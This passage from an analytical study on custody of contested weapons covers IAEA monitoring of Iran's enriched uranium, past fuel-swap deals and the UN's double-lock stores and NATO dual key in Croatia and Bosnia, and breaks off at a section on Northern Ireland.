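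By then the record already had a gap. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, destroying one of the Agency's four cameras there and badly damaging another. Iran blamed Israel. When Iran showed inspectors the remains in September, the destroyed camera's memory was missing. Iran did not let the Agency install new cameras until December, saying it needed to find out whether the attackers had used the old ones. This was one of many accusations that inspections were a cover for spying.

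On 8 June 2022 the Board of Governors criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and the other monitoring equipment that the 2015 deal had added. About 40 cameras remained under the ordinary safeguards agreement. Grossi warned that the Agency would be unable to reconstruct the record after three or four weeks, and no deal was reached in that time. The Agency later told its members that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, centrifuge rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. In 2023 Iran allowed some cameras back into workshops at Isfahan, but they could not show how many centrifuges it had made while the cameras were gone, and Iran kept the new recordings as well.

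The loss was serious because a few hundred unrecorded centrifuges could equip a small secret plant. But inspectors continued to visit the declared enrichment plants under the ordinary agreement and verify the enriched uranium they produced, so the Agency could still give a precise figure for Iran's stock in June 2025.

### After the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning and they never reached it. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, hitting the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly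 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

By the Agency's last estimate, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, its highest level, as of 13 June 2025. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and weapons usually require about 90 percent. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the lower levels, so going from 60 to 90 percent takes little further work. The Agency uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as its benchmark for one bomb. Iran's stock held about 265 kg (0.6 × 440.9), enough for ten by that measure.

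Under the Agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not checked it for 17 months. They could not say how much had survived the bombing, whether Iran had moved it, or whether it was still in the same chemical form.

In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on steps towards resuming inspections. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* quotes Grossi as saying that Iran would follow its new internal procedures, which would open the way to inspections and access. Grossi told the Board that Iran had let inspectors into almost all of the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. Iran did not let them into the bombed ones. Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions on Iran at the end of September,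 and on 20 November the Board passed another resolution against it. Araghchi then declared the Cairo agreement terminated, blaming the resolution for disrupting cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The Agency had reported before the vote that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Large-scale fighting later died down without a settlement. By June, Iran had collapsed tunnels leading to its uranium and mined the entrances, according to a CNN report based on sources familiar with US intelligence and summarised in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). The same sources said that US forces had prepared a ground mission to seize the material and that President Trump had blocked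 it. Iran therefore had a good reason to bury its uranium, but doing so also lets it claim, truthfully or not, that it can't reach the material or that the bombing destroyed it. Unlike an Agency seal, the rubble keeps people out but gives the Agency no record of what is behind it.

Grossi and Western governments believe that most of the stock still exists. Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026) reports that Grossi said in July it was probably still at Iran's nuclear facilities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* describes a tunnel complex at Isfahan where, according to diplomats, Iran has kept much of it. These judgments may well be right, but they depend on intelligence and satellite pictures, which can show that an entrance is blocked but not whether a truck left beforehand.

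### Why Iran refuses inspection, and why others insist

Iran argues that inspection cannot resume under threat of attack. In a letter quoted in the Agency's November 2026 report, it complained that the US president had publicly threatened to strike again, "particularly targeting its nuclear facilities", according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran said it remained committed to full safeguards once conditions allowed. It also objected to a US offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asked the Agency to keep what it learned confidential.

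The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board on 19 November that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning. They accused Iran of stonewalling and said the Agency had been unable to track the uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. The Agency and Western governments maintain that Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies.

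Both arguments have some force. Iran has a legal duty to account for the material, and a state secretly using it to work towards a bomb would behave just as Iran is behaving. But if Iran told the Agency where the uranium was, the United States and Israel might find out and bomb the site. Under its confidentiality rules, the Agency should not pass detailed safeguards data to individual states, but it reports to a Board on which the United States sits. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) complained in September that the Board had adopted a US-sponsored resolution in June. At the same meeting, the four Western powers called the Agency's work "professional, independent, and impartial", according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). This praise probably did little to reassure Iran, since the United States,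 one of the four, had bombed the sites the Agency wanted to inspect.

The Agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back, but even full access would not restore the old record. Inspectors could weigh whatever Iran showed them and compare it with the earlier figure of 440.9 kg. If 30 kg were missing, they would have to decide whether it was under the rubble, had leaked from a broken container, or was somewhere else.

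### The fuel swap and the Tehran Declaration

Moving the uranium to another country would make much of this unnecessary, an idea that long predates the present crisis. In 2009 Iran was running out of fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States had supplied in the 1960s and which makes medical isotopes. The reactor uses uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. Iran was then enriching only to about 3.5 percent, so it asked the Agency to help it buy the fuel.

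In October 2009 the Agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed to Iran, the United States, Russia and France that Iran send 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium, about three-quarters of its stock at the time, to Russia by the end of the year. Russia would enrich it further, France would turn it into fuel, and Iran would receive roughly 120 kg of fuel about a year after the shipment. The United States liked the plan because it would have left Iran with too little uranium for a bomb, at least for several months, while the two sides negotiated about the rest of the programme.

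The delay was the problem for Iran, because it would have surrendered most of its uranium at once and then waited a year for governments it distrusted to send fuel back. The United States had stopped supplying the reactor after Iran's 1979 revolution, and Iran had invested in a French enrichment company in the 1970s without getting the uranium it expected. President Ahmadinejad's government seemed interested at first, but politicians from several camps attacked the deal. Iran asked instead for a simultaneous exchange on its own soil, which would have removed its risk but also most of the benefit for the United States.

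ElBaradei then suggested that Turkey could hold the uranium until the fuel arrived. In an April 2010 letter to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, President Obama supported this idea and described the arrangement as an escrow. Turkey would return the uranium to Iran if the other countries failed to deliver the fuel.

Lula and Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went to Tehran the next month and secured the signed Tehran Declaration of 17 May 2010. Under its terms, Iran would deposit 1,200 kg of uranium in Turkey within a month of a final agreement and receive 120 kg of reactor fuel within a year. The uranium would remain Iran's property while in Turkey, and both Iran and the Agency could post observers there. If the other side did not respect the terms, Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request.

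Brazil and Turkey thought they had obtained what Obama had asked for. The United States answered that circumstances had changed. Iran's stock had grown to about 2,400 kg, so sending 1,200 kg abroad would now leave it with roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further. Iran had also begun enriching to nearly 20 percent in February. The swap was supposed to make this unnecessary, but Iranian officials said it would continue, and the Declaration did not mention it. The United States had meanwhile persuaded Russia and China to support new sanctions, and it announced a draft resolution the day after the signing. The Security Council adopted the sanctions on 9 June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against.

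The figures made the American objections reasonable, but Obama's letter had set the amount at 1,200 kg only a month before, when the stock was already well above its 2009 level. To Tehran, it looked as though Iran had accepted a condition it refused in 2009, sending its uranium abroad before getting the fuel, and had received sanctions in return.

The Declaration did not name anyone to decide whether its terms had been broken, a problem the parties never had to face. Read literally, the return clause required Turkey to send the uranium back at Iran's request if the terms were broken, with no arbitrator or waiting period. Iran would have wanted this, but for the United States it meant that the uranium could return to Iran in the middle of a crisis.

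### The shipment of 2015

The 2015 deal instead limited Iran for 15 years to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, in the form of the gas that centrifuges use. Iran had to dilute the rest or send it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. On 28 December 2015 a ship left Iran for Russia with more than 11,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, including some of the material enriched to nearly 20 percent. Iran received natural uranium in return. Kazakhstan supplied part of it and Norway helped with the cost.

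On 16 January 2016, less than three weeks after the ship sailed, the Agency confirmed that Iran had carried out its main commitments. The United States and the European Union lifted many of their sanctions the same day, and Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars in frozen assets. The deal also let Iran keep enriching uranium on a reduced scale, with about 5,000 centrifuges.

Iran had exchanged the uranium rather than depositing it, so Russia was not a custodian in the full sense and had no duty to return it. This avoided a dispute over who would decide when to give it back. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran could not reclaim the shipment, but it built up a new stock with the centrifuges it had kept and passed the 300 kg limit in July 2019.

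### The refusals of 2026

Since the 2026 war, Washington has wanted Iran to give up its uranium enriched to 60 percent and expects the material to be destroyed. Diplomats have often discussed Russia as a destination. Iran rejected a transfer at least five times in October and November.

On 20 October Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called the enriched material the property of the Islamic Republic, for use only inside the country, according to Sputnik's *Head of Iran's Security Council Says Enriched Nuclear Materials Will Not Leave* (2026). On 2 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, whether Iran was ready to send its highly enriched uranium to a third country and whether the subject had come up in talks in Qatar. He answered "No", according to Sputnik's *Iran Says Not Discussing Removal of Highly Enriched Uranium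 to Third Countries* (2026). Iran said it would not discuss its nuclear programme at all until the war ended and the United States lifted its naval blockade. On 9 November *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran's agenda* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, repeated the refusal to transfer the uranium.

Two days later Rezaei said that Iran would "not remove a single atom" and that it had informed Moscow. He had met President Putin in the Kremlin the week before, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). He also said Iran needed the uranium to design nuclear-powered ships and submarines, the Chinese news site ifeng reported, citing Iran's Tasnim agency. On 30 November Baghaei said the country's highest authorities had settled the matter.

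The naval explanation is technically possible, since American and British submarines run on highly enriched uranium. But Iran has no nuclear-powered vessels, and the standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection while it is used for naval propulsion. The explanation was therefore likely to make Washington more suspicious.

Iran's stronger reason is that it shipped its uranium out in 2015 and the United States withdrew from the deal less than three years later. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet in Oman, and the United States then joined the attack. Iran would now find it much harder to replace the uranium than it did after 2018, because its known enrichment plants are destroyed or badly damaged. The stock is also one of its few remaining bargaining assets. For the United States, leaving the material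 in Iran means trusting a government that already has enough for several bombs, has told nobody where it is, and lets no inspectors into the places where it might be.

### Price, return and the choice of holder

| Offer | Material and holder | What Iran would receive | Could the uranium come back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel swap, 2009 | 1,200 kg at about 3.5 percent, to Russia and then France | Reactor fuel after about a year | Only as finished fuel | Iran asked for an exchange on its own soil |
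| Tehran Declaration, 2010 | 1,200 kg at about 3.5 percent, deposited in Turkey | Reactor fuel within a year | Yes, at Iran's request if others broke the terms | The United States pressed ahead with sanctions |
| Nuclear deal, 2015 | More than 11,000 kg, mostly low-enriched, to Russia | Natural uranium, sanctions relief and limited enrichment | No | Iran shipped it |
| Proposals of 2026 | Whatever remains of 440.9 kg at 60 percent, possibly to Russia | No agreed terms | Washington wants it destroyed | Iran refuses |

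The choice of holder only partly explains why plans to send Iran's uranium abroad succeeded or failed. Russia was the destination in 2009, when the plan failed, and again in 2015, when it worked, though it had not become neutral in between. Russia had voted for sanctions against Iran in 2010 and wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb, but it had also built the reactor at Bushehr and supplied its fuel, so it had a business relationship to protect. Turkey was acceptable to Iran in 2010, and the United States had supported it as a holder only weeks before the plan collapsed. Finding an acceptable holder was therefore not enough to secure a deal that year, though an unacceptable one could presumably have prevented it.

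A right to get the uranium back did not decide the outcome either. The Declaration gave Iran the strongest such right and was never carried out, while the 2015 shipment went ahead without one. The right mattered in 2009 and 2010 because Iran would have had to wait a year for what it was promised in exchange. In 2015 Iran received what it was promised within weeks, partly in natural uranium. If the other side broke its promises, Iran could also use its centrifuges to replace the enriched uranium, though more slowly than by getting it back.

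What Iran received in return seems to have mattered most. It valued the end of sanctions and acceptance of its enrichment programme far more than fuel for one small reactor. The terms also had to satisfy Washington. The 2015 deal tightly limited the whole stock and brought much closer monitoring, while the Declaration covered only about half of the stock. Only one shipment succeeded, so other explanations are hard to rule out. Iran had elected Hassan Rouhani president in 2013 after he campaigned on ending its isolation, and years of sanctions had badly damaged its economy.

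Compensating Iran generously for its uranium with money and trade would be harder in 2026, even if both governments wanted to. Iran already demands sanctions relief, access to frozen funds, an end to the blockade and an end to fighting in Lebanon in return for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route that the war has nearly closed. Money and trade also would not address Iran's fear that the United States might take the uranium and then return to sanctions or bombing. A holder with a duty to return the uranium would address that fear better, but Washington would then face the risk it disliked in 2010, that Iran could reclaim the material, which is now much closer to weapons grade. If the holder destroyed or diluted the uranium on arrival to remove that risk, Iran would have nothing to reclaim if the United States broke the deal.

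## UN locks on weapons and the UN's veto over air strikes in Croatia and Bosnia

Between 1992 and 1995, the UN took custody of tanks and artillery in the middle of the wars in Croatia and Bosnia. Unlike Iran's uranium, which the plans would have moved abroad, these weapons stayed on their owners' territory. The UN also held one of two keys to NATO's air strikes, which gave it a say over the use of force. Both jobs put small groups of UN soldiers within reach of the armies they were trying to restrain, and Serb forces repeatedly took them hostage.

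### Two locks on each store

When Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991, many Serbs there took up arms against it, with help from the Yugoslav army. Around the end of the year the two sides accepted a plan by Cyrus Vance, the UN's envoy. The Yugoslav army would leave, the local Serb units would give up their weapons and disband, and UN troops would protect the population of four sectors where many Serbs lived. The plan left open who would eventually govern these areas. Croatia expected the UN to return them, while the local Serbs expected the UN to protect them as they built a state of their own.

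When the UN Protection Force began to deploy in March 1992, the Yugoslav army was already passing many of its heavy weapons to the local Serbs. *Managing Arms in Peace Processes* (Ekwall-Uebelhart, Raevsky and Potgieter, 1996) explains that the Serbs put their tanks, artillery, mortars and anti-aircraft guns into stores with two locks. The UN controlled one lock and a local Serb authority the other, so neither could open a store alone.

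Because of the second lock, the Serbs knew the UN could not quietly hand their tanks to Croatia. The UN's lock gave the UN much less protection against the Serbs, who held the surrounding land and could break into the stores. There were about 200 stores, and UN troops in Croatia could use force only in self-defence.

On 22 January 1993, Croatian forces attacked through the UN's lines towards Maslenica, where a destroyed bridge had cut the road to the Dalmatian coast. Soon afterwards, Serb forces took heavy weapons out of the UN's depots, according to *The Second Serbian-Croatian War* (Svarm, 1993), a report for the Belgrade magazine Vreme. They also kept about 20 UN soldiers, most of them French, in a hotel in Benkovac. Serb officials said this was for the soldiers' safety, but also accused the French of helping the Croatian side.

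The Serbs blamed their casualties on having left their heavy weapons with the UN. In their view, they had accepted UN custody of the weapons in return for protection, and the UN had failed to protect them.

Three days after the attack, the UN Security Council, in resolution 802 (1993), demanded that Croatian forces withdraw and that the weapons "be returned immediately". The resolution set no deadline and threatened no penalty. Croatia did not withdraw, and the Serbs did not return the weapons. In April the two sides signed an agreement to do both under the supervision of 2,000 additional UN troops, but the troops never came and the fighting continued. Another agreement failed in July because each side made its own compliance depend on the other's. General Satish Nambiar, the UN force's first commander, later said that the Croatian attack "put everything back to zero".

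The Security Council strengthened the force's mandate in February 1993, but only so that UN troops could better protect themselves and move freely. By March 1995 some Serb tanks were again in UN-controlled storage, but the Serbs still took them out at will. That month they removed 13 tanks and three armoured vehicles from a depot in eastern Croatia for a military exercise, the Croatian news agency Hina (1995) reported.

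### The sector where the weapons stayed put

In one of the four areas, Sector West, the Serbs left their weapons in the stores in January 1993. Both Croats and Serbs lived there, and the UN had disarmed both groups within about three weeks in the summer of 1992. Each side still owned its weapons and could maintain them. The UN had also repaired buildings, distributed aid and arranged for displaced people to visit their old villages.

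When news of the Croatian attack arrived, local Serb commanders mobilised their men and considered seizing the weapons. The UN's sector commander, General Carlos Zabala, and its civil affairs chief, Gerard Fischer, spent the night persuading the Serbs that the UN would protect them. Zabala and Fischer then had to persuade the Croats, who had moved troops forward in response, to pull back.

Raevsky, who wrote the study's chapter on Sector West, says the UN had sole control of the weapons there. But another chapter describes double locks in Sector West as well, so the number of locks seems a weak explanation. Zabala's promise of protection and the trust he had built over the previous months seem a better one.

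The promise failed on 1 May 1995, when about 7,200 Croatian troops attacked the sector. The UN had a little over 2,000 soldiers there and no tanks, and its troops did not resist. Serb tanks and artillery were still under UN supervision, and the Serbs had no time to get them into position. The town of Okučani fell the next day, and about 13,200 Serbs fled. A Russian army newspaper reported that UN headquarters in Zagreb had ordered its troops off the main highway an hour before the attack. Raevsky says other sources in the area confirmed this. He argues that two good battalions could have held the highway long enough to inflict significant losses on the attackers, and that the decision not to try was political.

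The stored weapons might not have saved Sector West. The Serbs were short of men, and in August Croatia overran most of their remaining territory in a few days, even though the forces there had heavy weapons. But the Serbs of Sector West had trusted the UN's word and had even less chance to defend themselves.

### The guns around Sarajevo

Bosnia's war began in 1992, and Bosnian Serb forces surrounded the capital, Sarajevo. In 1993 they fired an average of about 1,000 shells a day into the city. On 5 February 1994 a mortar round killed 68 people in a market. In response, NATO's governing council gave both sides ten days from 9 February to move their heavy weapons at least 20 km from the city centre or place them under UN control. After that, NATO would bomb any heavy weapons still within 20 km and outside UN control.

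A few hours before NATO's announcement, UN negotiators had persuaded the two armies to agree orally to similar terms. Ekwall-Uebelhart thinks the agreement mattered because it let the Serbs withdraw their guns without appearing to give in to NATO. Russia also offered to send 800 soldiers, whom the Serbs regarded as friendly. But the threat of bombing surely helped too, since the Serbs did not agree to complete the withdrawal until three days before the deadline.

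The Serbs moved many guns out of the zone and left others at eight UN "collection points". The UN counted 260 Serb weapons on 21 February, though another count found 286. The Bosnian government, whose army was mostly Muslim, handed over about 80. Yasushi Akashi, the senior UN official in the region, told a 2015 conference in The Hague that the Serbs wanted as many sites as possible and the government wanted as few as possible (*International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide*, transcript, 2015). The UN planned to put 40 to 60 soldiers at each site. More sites would spread the guards more thinly, making it easier for the Serbs to take their weapons back.

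A reporter visited one of the sites, at the mountain village of Osjek, on the day of the deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Above Sarajevo, Control of Arms Far From Clear* describes 18 guns scattered over about a square mile of snowy hillside, some still pointing at the city. About 20 British soldiers under Second Lieutenant Spike Martin were guarding the guns, and the local Serbs outnumbered the soldiers by at least three to one. Martin's men could see only one of the guns, a howitzer that the Serbs had hitched to a truck and parked about 100 yards from the British camp. The local Serb commander had kept the keys to the truck.

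Some of the other guns were at least half an hour's walk away. The British had not inspected or disabled any of them, and Martin didn't know how many were ready to fire because the Serb commander had not yet told him. An American liaison officer told the reporter that the British would "blow them out of existence" if anyone tried to take the guns. Martin said his orders allowed him to fire only in self-defence, which he took to mean when his men's lives were in danger. In 1992 the UN had defined self-defence more broadly for its aid escorts in Bosnia, to include resisting anyone who used force to stop them doing their job. A similar reading might have let Martin defend the guns, but 20 men could hardly have held off the Serbs around them.

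For about a year the arrangement worked better than these details suggest. There was little shelling of Sarajevo, civilians could move more freely, and the UN usually got missing weapons back by negotiation. But the UN could hold the guns at Osjek only while the Serbs did not want them badly enough to take them back.

### Who could send the aircraft

The NATO air strikes that were supposed to back up the collection points needed the UN's consent. Under rules that NATO's council approved in August 1993, the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, the UN's Force Commander in Zagreb and the NATO commander for southern Europe in Naples had to agree on each strike. Officials called this the dual key. In practice Akashi, as Boutros-Ghali's special representative, also had to approve the UN's requests.

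The UN distinguished between two uses of aircraft. Close air support protected UN troops under immediate attack, for example by bombing a tank that was firing at them. An air strike served a wider military or political purpose and could hit a target far from the fighting.

The dual key arose because the UN had troops on the ground delivering aid while NATO had aircraft overhead, and each answered to a different headquarters. General Rupert Smith, who worked on the problem in London and later commanded the UN's troops in Bosnia, told the Hague conference that any military staff college would throw out an officer who proposed such a plan. A NATO liaison officer in Zagreb gave Akashi a plate inscribed "Duel Key".

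When troops under fire requested close air support, their battalion passed the request up through UN headquarters in Sarajevo to Zagreb, and NATO had to agree separately. The first request, on 12 March 1994, came from a French unit near the town of Bihać after rounds from a Serb tank landed close to its positions. No aircraft attacked. The UN's 1999 report on the fall of Srebrenica attributed this to delays in approval, while Boutros-Ghali had earlier blamed bad weather. Both explanations may be true, since the weather could have changed during the delay.

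A month later the system worked, with serious consequences for the guards at Sarajevo. Serb forces were attacking Goražde, one of six besieged towns that the UN had declared "safe areas". On the afternoon of 10 April the UN asked for close air support, and at 6.26 p.m. American F-16s dropped three bombs, destroying an artillery command post. The shelling stopped, resumed the next day, and stopped again after a second air attack. On 14 April the Serbs seized about 150 UN personnel, most of them guards at the collection points around Sarajevo, some 50 km from the bombing. The Serbs later agreed to release them and observe a ceasefire in return for an end to NATO patrols over Goražde.

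The guards were supposed to make it harder for the Serbs to use their guns, but they also gave the Serbs a way to make the UN hesitate to approve air strikes.

### August 1994 and May 1995

At 3.50 a.m. on 5 August 1994, Serb soldiers took a tank and other armoured vehicles from a collection point that Ukrainian troops were guarding at Ilidža, a suburb of Sarajevo. A few hours later a UN general demanded them back and warned of air strikes, according to Hina (1994). That day, at the UN's request, NATO aircraft destroyed a different Serb armoured vehicle elsewhere in the zone. The Serbs had returned all five of the weapons they took by 3.30 p.m. on 6 August, Hina reported.

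The second test came after a four-month truce expired on 1 May 1995 and both sides returned to war. Hina (1995) reported that on 17 May Serb forces broke into three UN-controlled weapons stores and fired 63 mortar shells at Sarajevo. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Security Council Resolutions 982 (1995)* (1995), the Serbs removed two heavy weapons from a collection point on 22 May. Two days later they fired from inside several other collection points and removed three more weapons, while government troops fired from within the city. The fighting that day killed 16 people and wounded at least 60.

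Smith, by now the UN's commander in Bosnia, gave both sides until noon on 25 May to stop firing heavy weapons. The Serbs also had to return four of the heavy weapons they had taken. By noon on 26 May, each side had to withdraw its other heavy weapons from the zone or put them under UN control. UN officials told Hina that the Bosnian army had complied and the Serbs had not, although Boutros-Ghali later reported that the UN had difficulty checking either side.

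The UN knew that bombing would endanger its guards, but it left most of them where the Serbs could capture them because it could not keep custody of the weapons without guards. Boutros-Ghali explained that it would have made little sense to bomb the Serbs to make them return a few guns if nobody was at the collection points to receive them. The UN also did not want to abandon the hundreds of weapons still in storage.

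At 4.20 p.m. on 25 May, NATO bombed two bunkers at an ammunition dump near Pale, the Bosnian Serbs' headquarters. The Serbs surrounded several collection points and shelled five of the six safe areas. In Tuzla the shelling killed about 70 civilians and injured more than 130. NATO bombed the dump's six remaining bunkers at 10.30 the next morning. The Serbs then surrounded more collection points, seized UN military observers and used some of them as human shields at places NATO might bomb.

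On 27 May Serb soldiers also captured a UN post at Sarajevo's Vrbanja bridge. UN troops retook it, but two of them were killed and 14 wounded. By 30 May the Serbs were detaining 199 UN personnel and blocking another 224 from leaving their positions. The UN had lost control of every collection point in the Sarajevo zone, and Boutros-Ghali put off further military action.

Two differences may explain why the Serbs returned the weapons in August 1994 but took hostages in May 1995. They had already discovered the value of hostages at Goražde, four months before the Ilidža raid, but they had since used the tactic on a larger scale. After NATO strikes in November 1994, they detained more than 400 UN personnel and released the last of them only after three weeks of negotiation. The May strikes also did more damage than the August attack, which hit a single vehicle.

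The Bosnian Serbs' need for the weapons probably mattered most. In August 1994 Serbia had just closed its border to most of their supplies, and they may have wanted to avoid a second quarrel over five vehicles. By May 1995 the Bosnian Serbs were fighting for ground around Sarajevo and wanted their artillery. The August case is therefore weak evidence that bombing makes custody work, especially since weapons in Northern Ireland and Nepal later stayed in storage without any threat of bombing.

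### Srebrenica and the move to military commanders

Srebrenica, in eastern Bosnia, was another of the safe areas. A few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers were stationed there when Bosnian Serb forces attacked on 6 July 1995. The town's Muslim defenders asked the Dutch to return the weapons they had handed over under a 1993 agreement, and the Dutch refused. The weapons were few and mostly old, so returning them would probably not have changed the outcome, but the UN was withholding them from people it could not protect.

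The Dutch asked for close air support that day, but their superiors discouraged the request. They asked again on 8 July as Serb forces attacked one of their observation posts, and again no aircraft came. UN officials in Sarajevo and Zagreb believed the Serbs wanted only the southern part of the enclave, according to the FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone*. On the evening of 10 July the Force Commander, General Bernard Janvier, considered another request but put off a decision because the Serb advance seemed to have paused.

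The Dutch expected massive air strikes at dawn the next day, but the UN had not ordered any. Their new request for close air support had to pass through Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb, and Janvier and Akashi approved it only at about 12.15 p.m. By then the aircraft that had been waiting over the Adriatic since early morning had gone back to Italy to refuel. Two Dutch F-16s dropped bombs at about 2.40 p.m., as Serb troops were entering the town. The Serbs threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured and to shell the refugees, and the bombing stopped. Over the following days Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys.

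The dual key remained in place, but on 26 July Boutros-Ghali transferred the UN's key from civilian officials to Janvier, giving him authority over air strikes and close air support. Janvier could delegate the authority for close air support to Smith in Sarajevo.

The new arrangement faced its first major test on 28 August, when shells killed dozens of people near the Sarajevo market. Janvier was away, so Smith made the UN's decision. He and NATO's commander in Naples agreed to begin a bombing campaign, which started on 30 August. Fewer peacekeepers were at risk of being taken hostage, because the UN had already given up the collection points in Serb territory and British troops had just left Goražde. In mid-September the Bosnian Serbs agreed to withdraw their heavy weapons from around Sarajevo.

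### The dispute over the UN's key

Participants in the Hague conference agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015). At Srebrenica, a request for air support had to pass through several headquarters while Serb troops were advancing on the town. The UN also limited attacks it approved. In November 1994, NATO wanted to disable the entire Serb-held airfield at Udbina, but the UN insisted that the bombers hit only the runway and spare the aircraft.

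Critics also argue that the UN's hesitation encouraged Serb attacks. UN officials who reviewed the Goražde offensive concluded that the Serbs had advanced in steps, pausing to see whether NATO would use force. In August 1995 Milan Gvero, a senior general, told the Bosnian Serb assembly that the Serbs had decided to take Srebrenica once they judged that outside powers would not react immediately. He cited the lack of reaction when Croatia captured Sector West. The UN's failure to protect Serbs there may therefore have contributed to its failure to protect Muslims at Srebrenica.

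Boutros-Ghali defended the dual key as "of such vital importance" because NATO's air actions could have unforeseeable consequences for UN troops on the ground. The UN also needed the Serbs' consent to move aid convoys through the roughly 70 percent of Bosnia they controlled. General Michael Rose, Smith's predecessor, said he could not forget that 2.7 million people depended on that aid. The hostage crises of April and November 1994 and May 1995 showed that the danger to UN troops was real.

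Boutros-Ghali claimed that every Force Commander had agreed with him about air power. But General Jean Cot, who held the post until early 1994, had publicly demanded the right to use it to protect UN troops, and Boutros-Ghali asked France to replace him.

He also rejected fixed rules for deciding when to bomb. In 1993 the Force Commander had warned that if the UN published its criteria, the armies could carry out attacks just below the threshold. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law concedes that its treaty-based circuit breaker has the same weakness. Keeping the UN's criteria secret was supposed to make the Serbs cautious, but by 1995 they had seen how reluctant the UN was to bomb and could guess fairly well what it would tolerate.

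NATO also refused some attacks. After a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft over Goražde in April 1994, NATO's commander said he would approve no more attacks on individual tanks and guns, because they were too dangerous for his pilots. Later that year NATO turned down a UN proposal to attack Bosnian government weapons that were also in violation of the rules. All the air attacks that the UN requested up to May 1995, nine by Boutros-Ghali's count, were against Serb targets. This made it harder for the UN to appear neutral, although the Serbs had committed most of the violations.

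Governments also had doubts about bombing. According to the Holocaust Museum's report, the United States, France and Britain agreed on an unpublicised pause in bombing in June 1995, a month before Srebrenica fell. If so, a faster UN decision might not have produced a large air campaign, though it could have brought close air support to the Dutch troops hours earlier.

The bombing campaign of August 1995 does not settle the argument, because several things were different by then. A soldier held the UN's key, the massacre had changed minds in Western governments, and Britain and France had placed artillery near Sarajevo. The UN also had much less to lose, because fewer peacekeepers were within the Serbs' reach. NATO and the UN still used a dual key, but both now wanted to use force, which suggests that requiring two consents had not been the whole problem.

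### From a veto to a stop code

If Akashi could not decide, NATO's bombers stayed away, whereas drones with a stop code would go on firing while its holder hesitated.

A renewable permission is closer to what the UN had, since inaction would prevent the weapons from being used. But the bombers were safe at their bases in Italy while the UN decided. A drone fleet that lost its permission during a battle might be directly facing an enemy, and its owner would know this when deciding whether to accept the arrangement.

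NATO also had its own reasons to respect the UN's refusals, since many of the UN soldiers at risk came from NATO countries. The closest the warring armies came to accepting similar UN control over their own weapons was the double lock in Croatia, which the Serbs broke as soon as they thought they needed their guns.

NATO paused its bombing once, on 1 September 1995, so that Janvier could negotiate with the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, and resumed it four days later when the Serbs failed to meet its terms. NATO could wait safely because the Serbs had no way of attacking its air bases. Two states whose drones were already shooting at each other would not have that safety.

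The holder of a halt key would not need to post soldiers beside either side's drones, so it could avoid the danger the guards at Sarajevo faced. But either side might still threaten its citizens, embassies or trade. Bosnia suggests that such threats would affect its decisions even if nobody could seize the key.

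## Weapons handed to outside monitors in Northern Ireland, Nepal and Gaza

The outside monitors who checked the weapons of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and of Nepal's Maoist rebels could not call in air strikes and had no troops guarding the stores. Either group could have taken its weapons back and returned to war, as Serb forces did with tanks and guns from UN stores in Croatia and Bosnia, but neither did. Negotiators have since proposed a similar arrangement in Gaza for the weapons of Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that attacked Israel in October 2023, but it had not been put into effect by early December 2026.

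### Northern Ireland's commission

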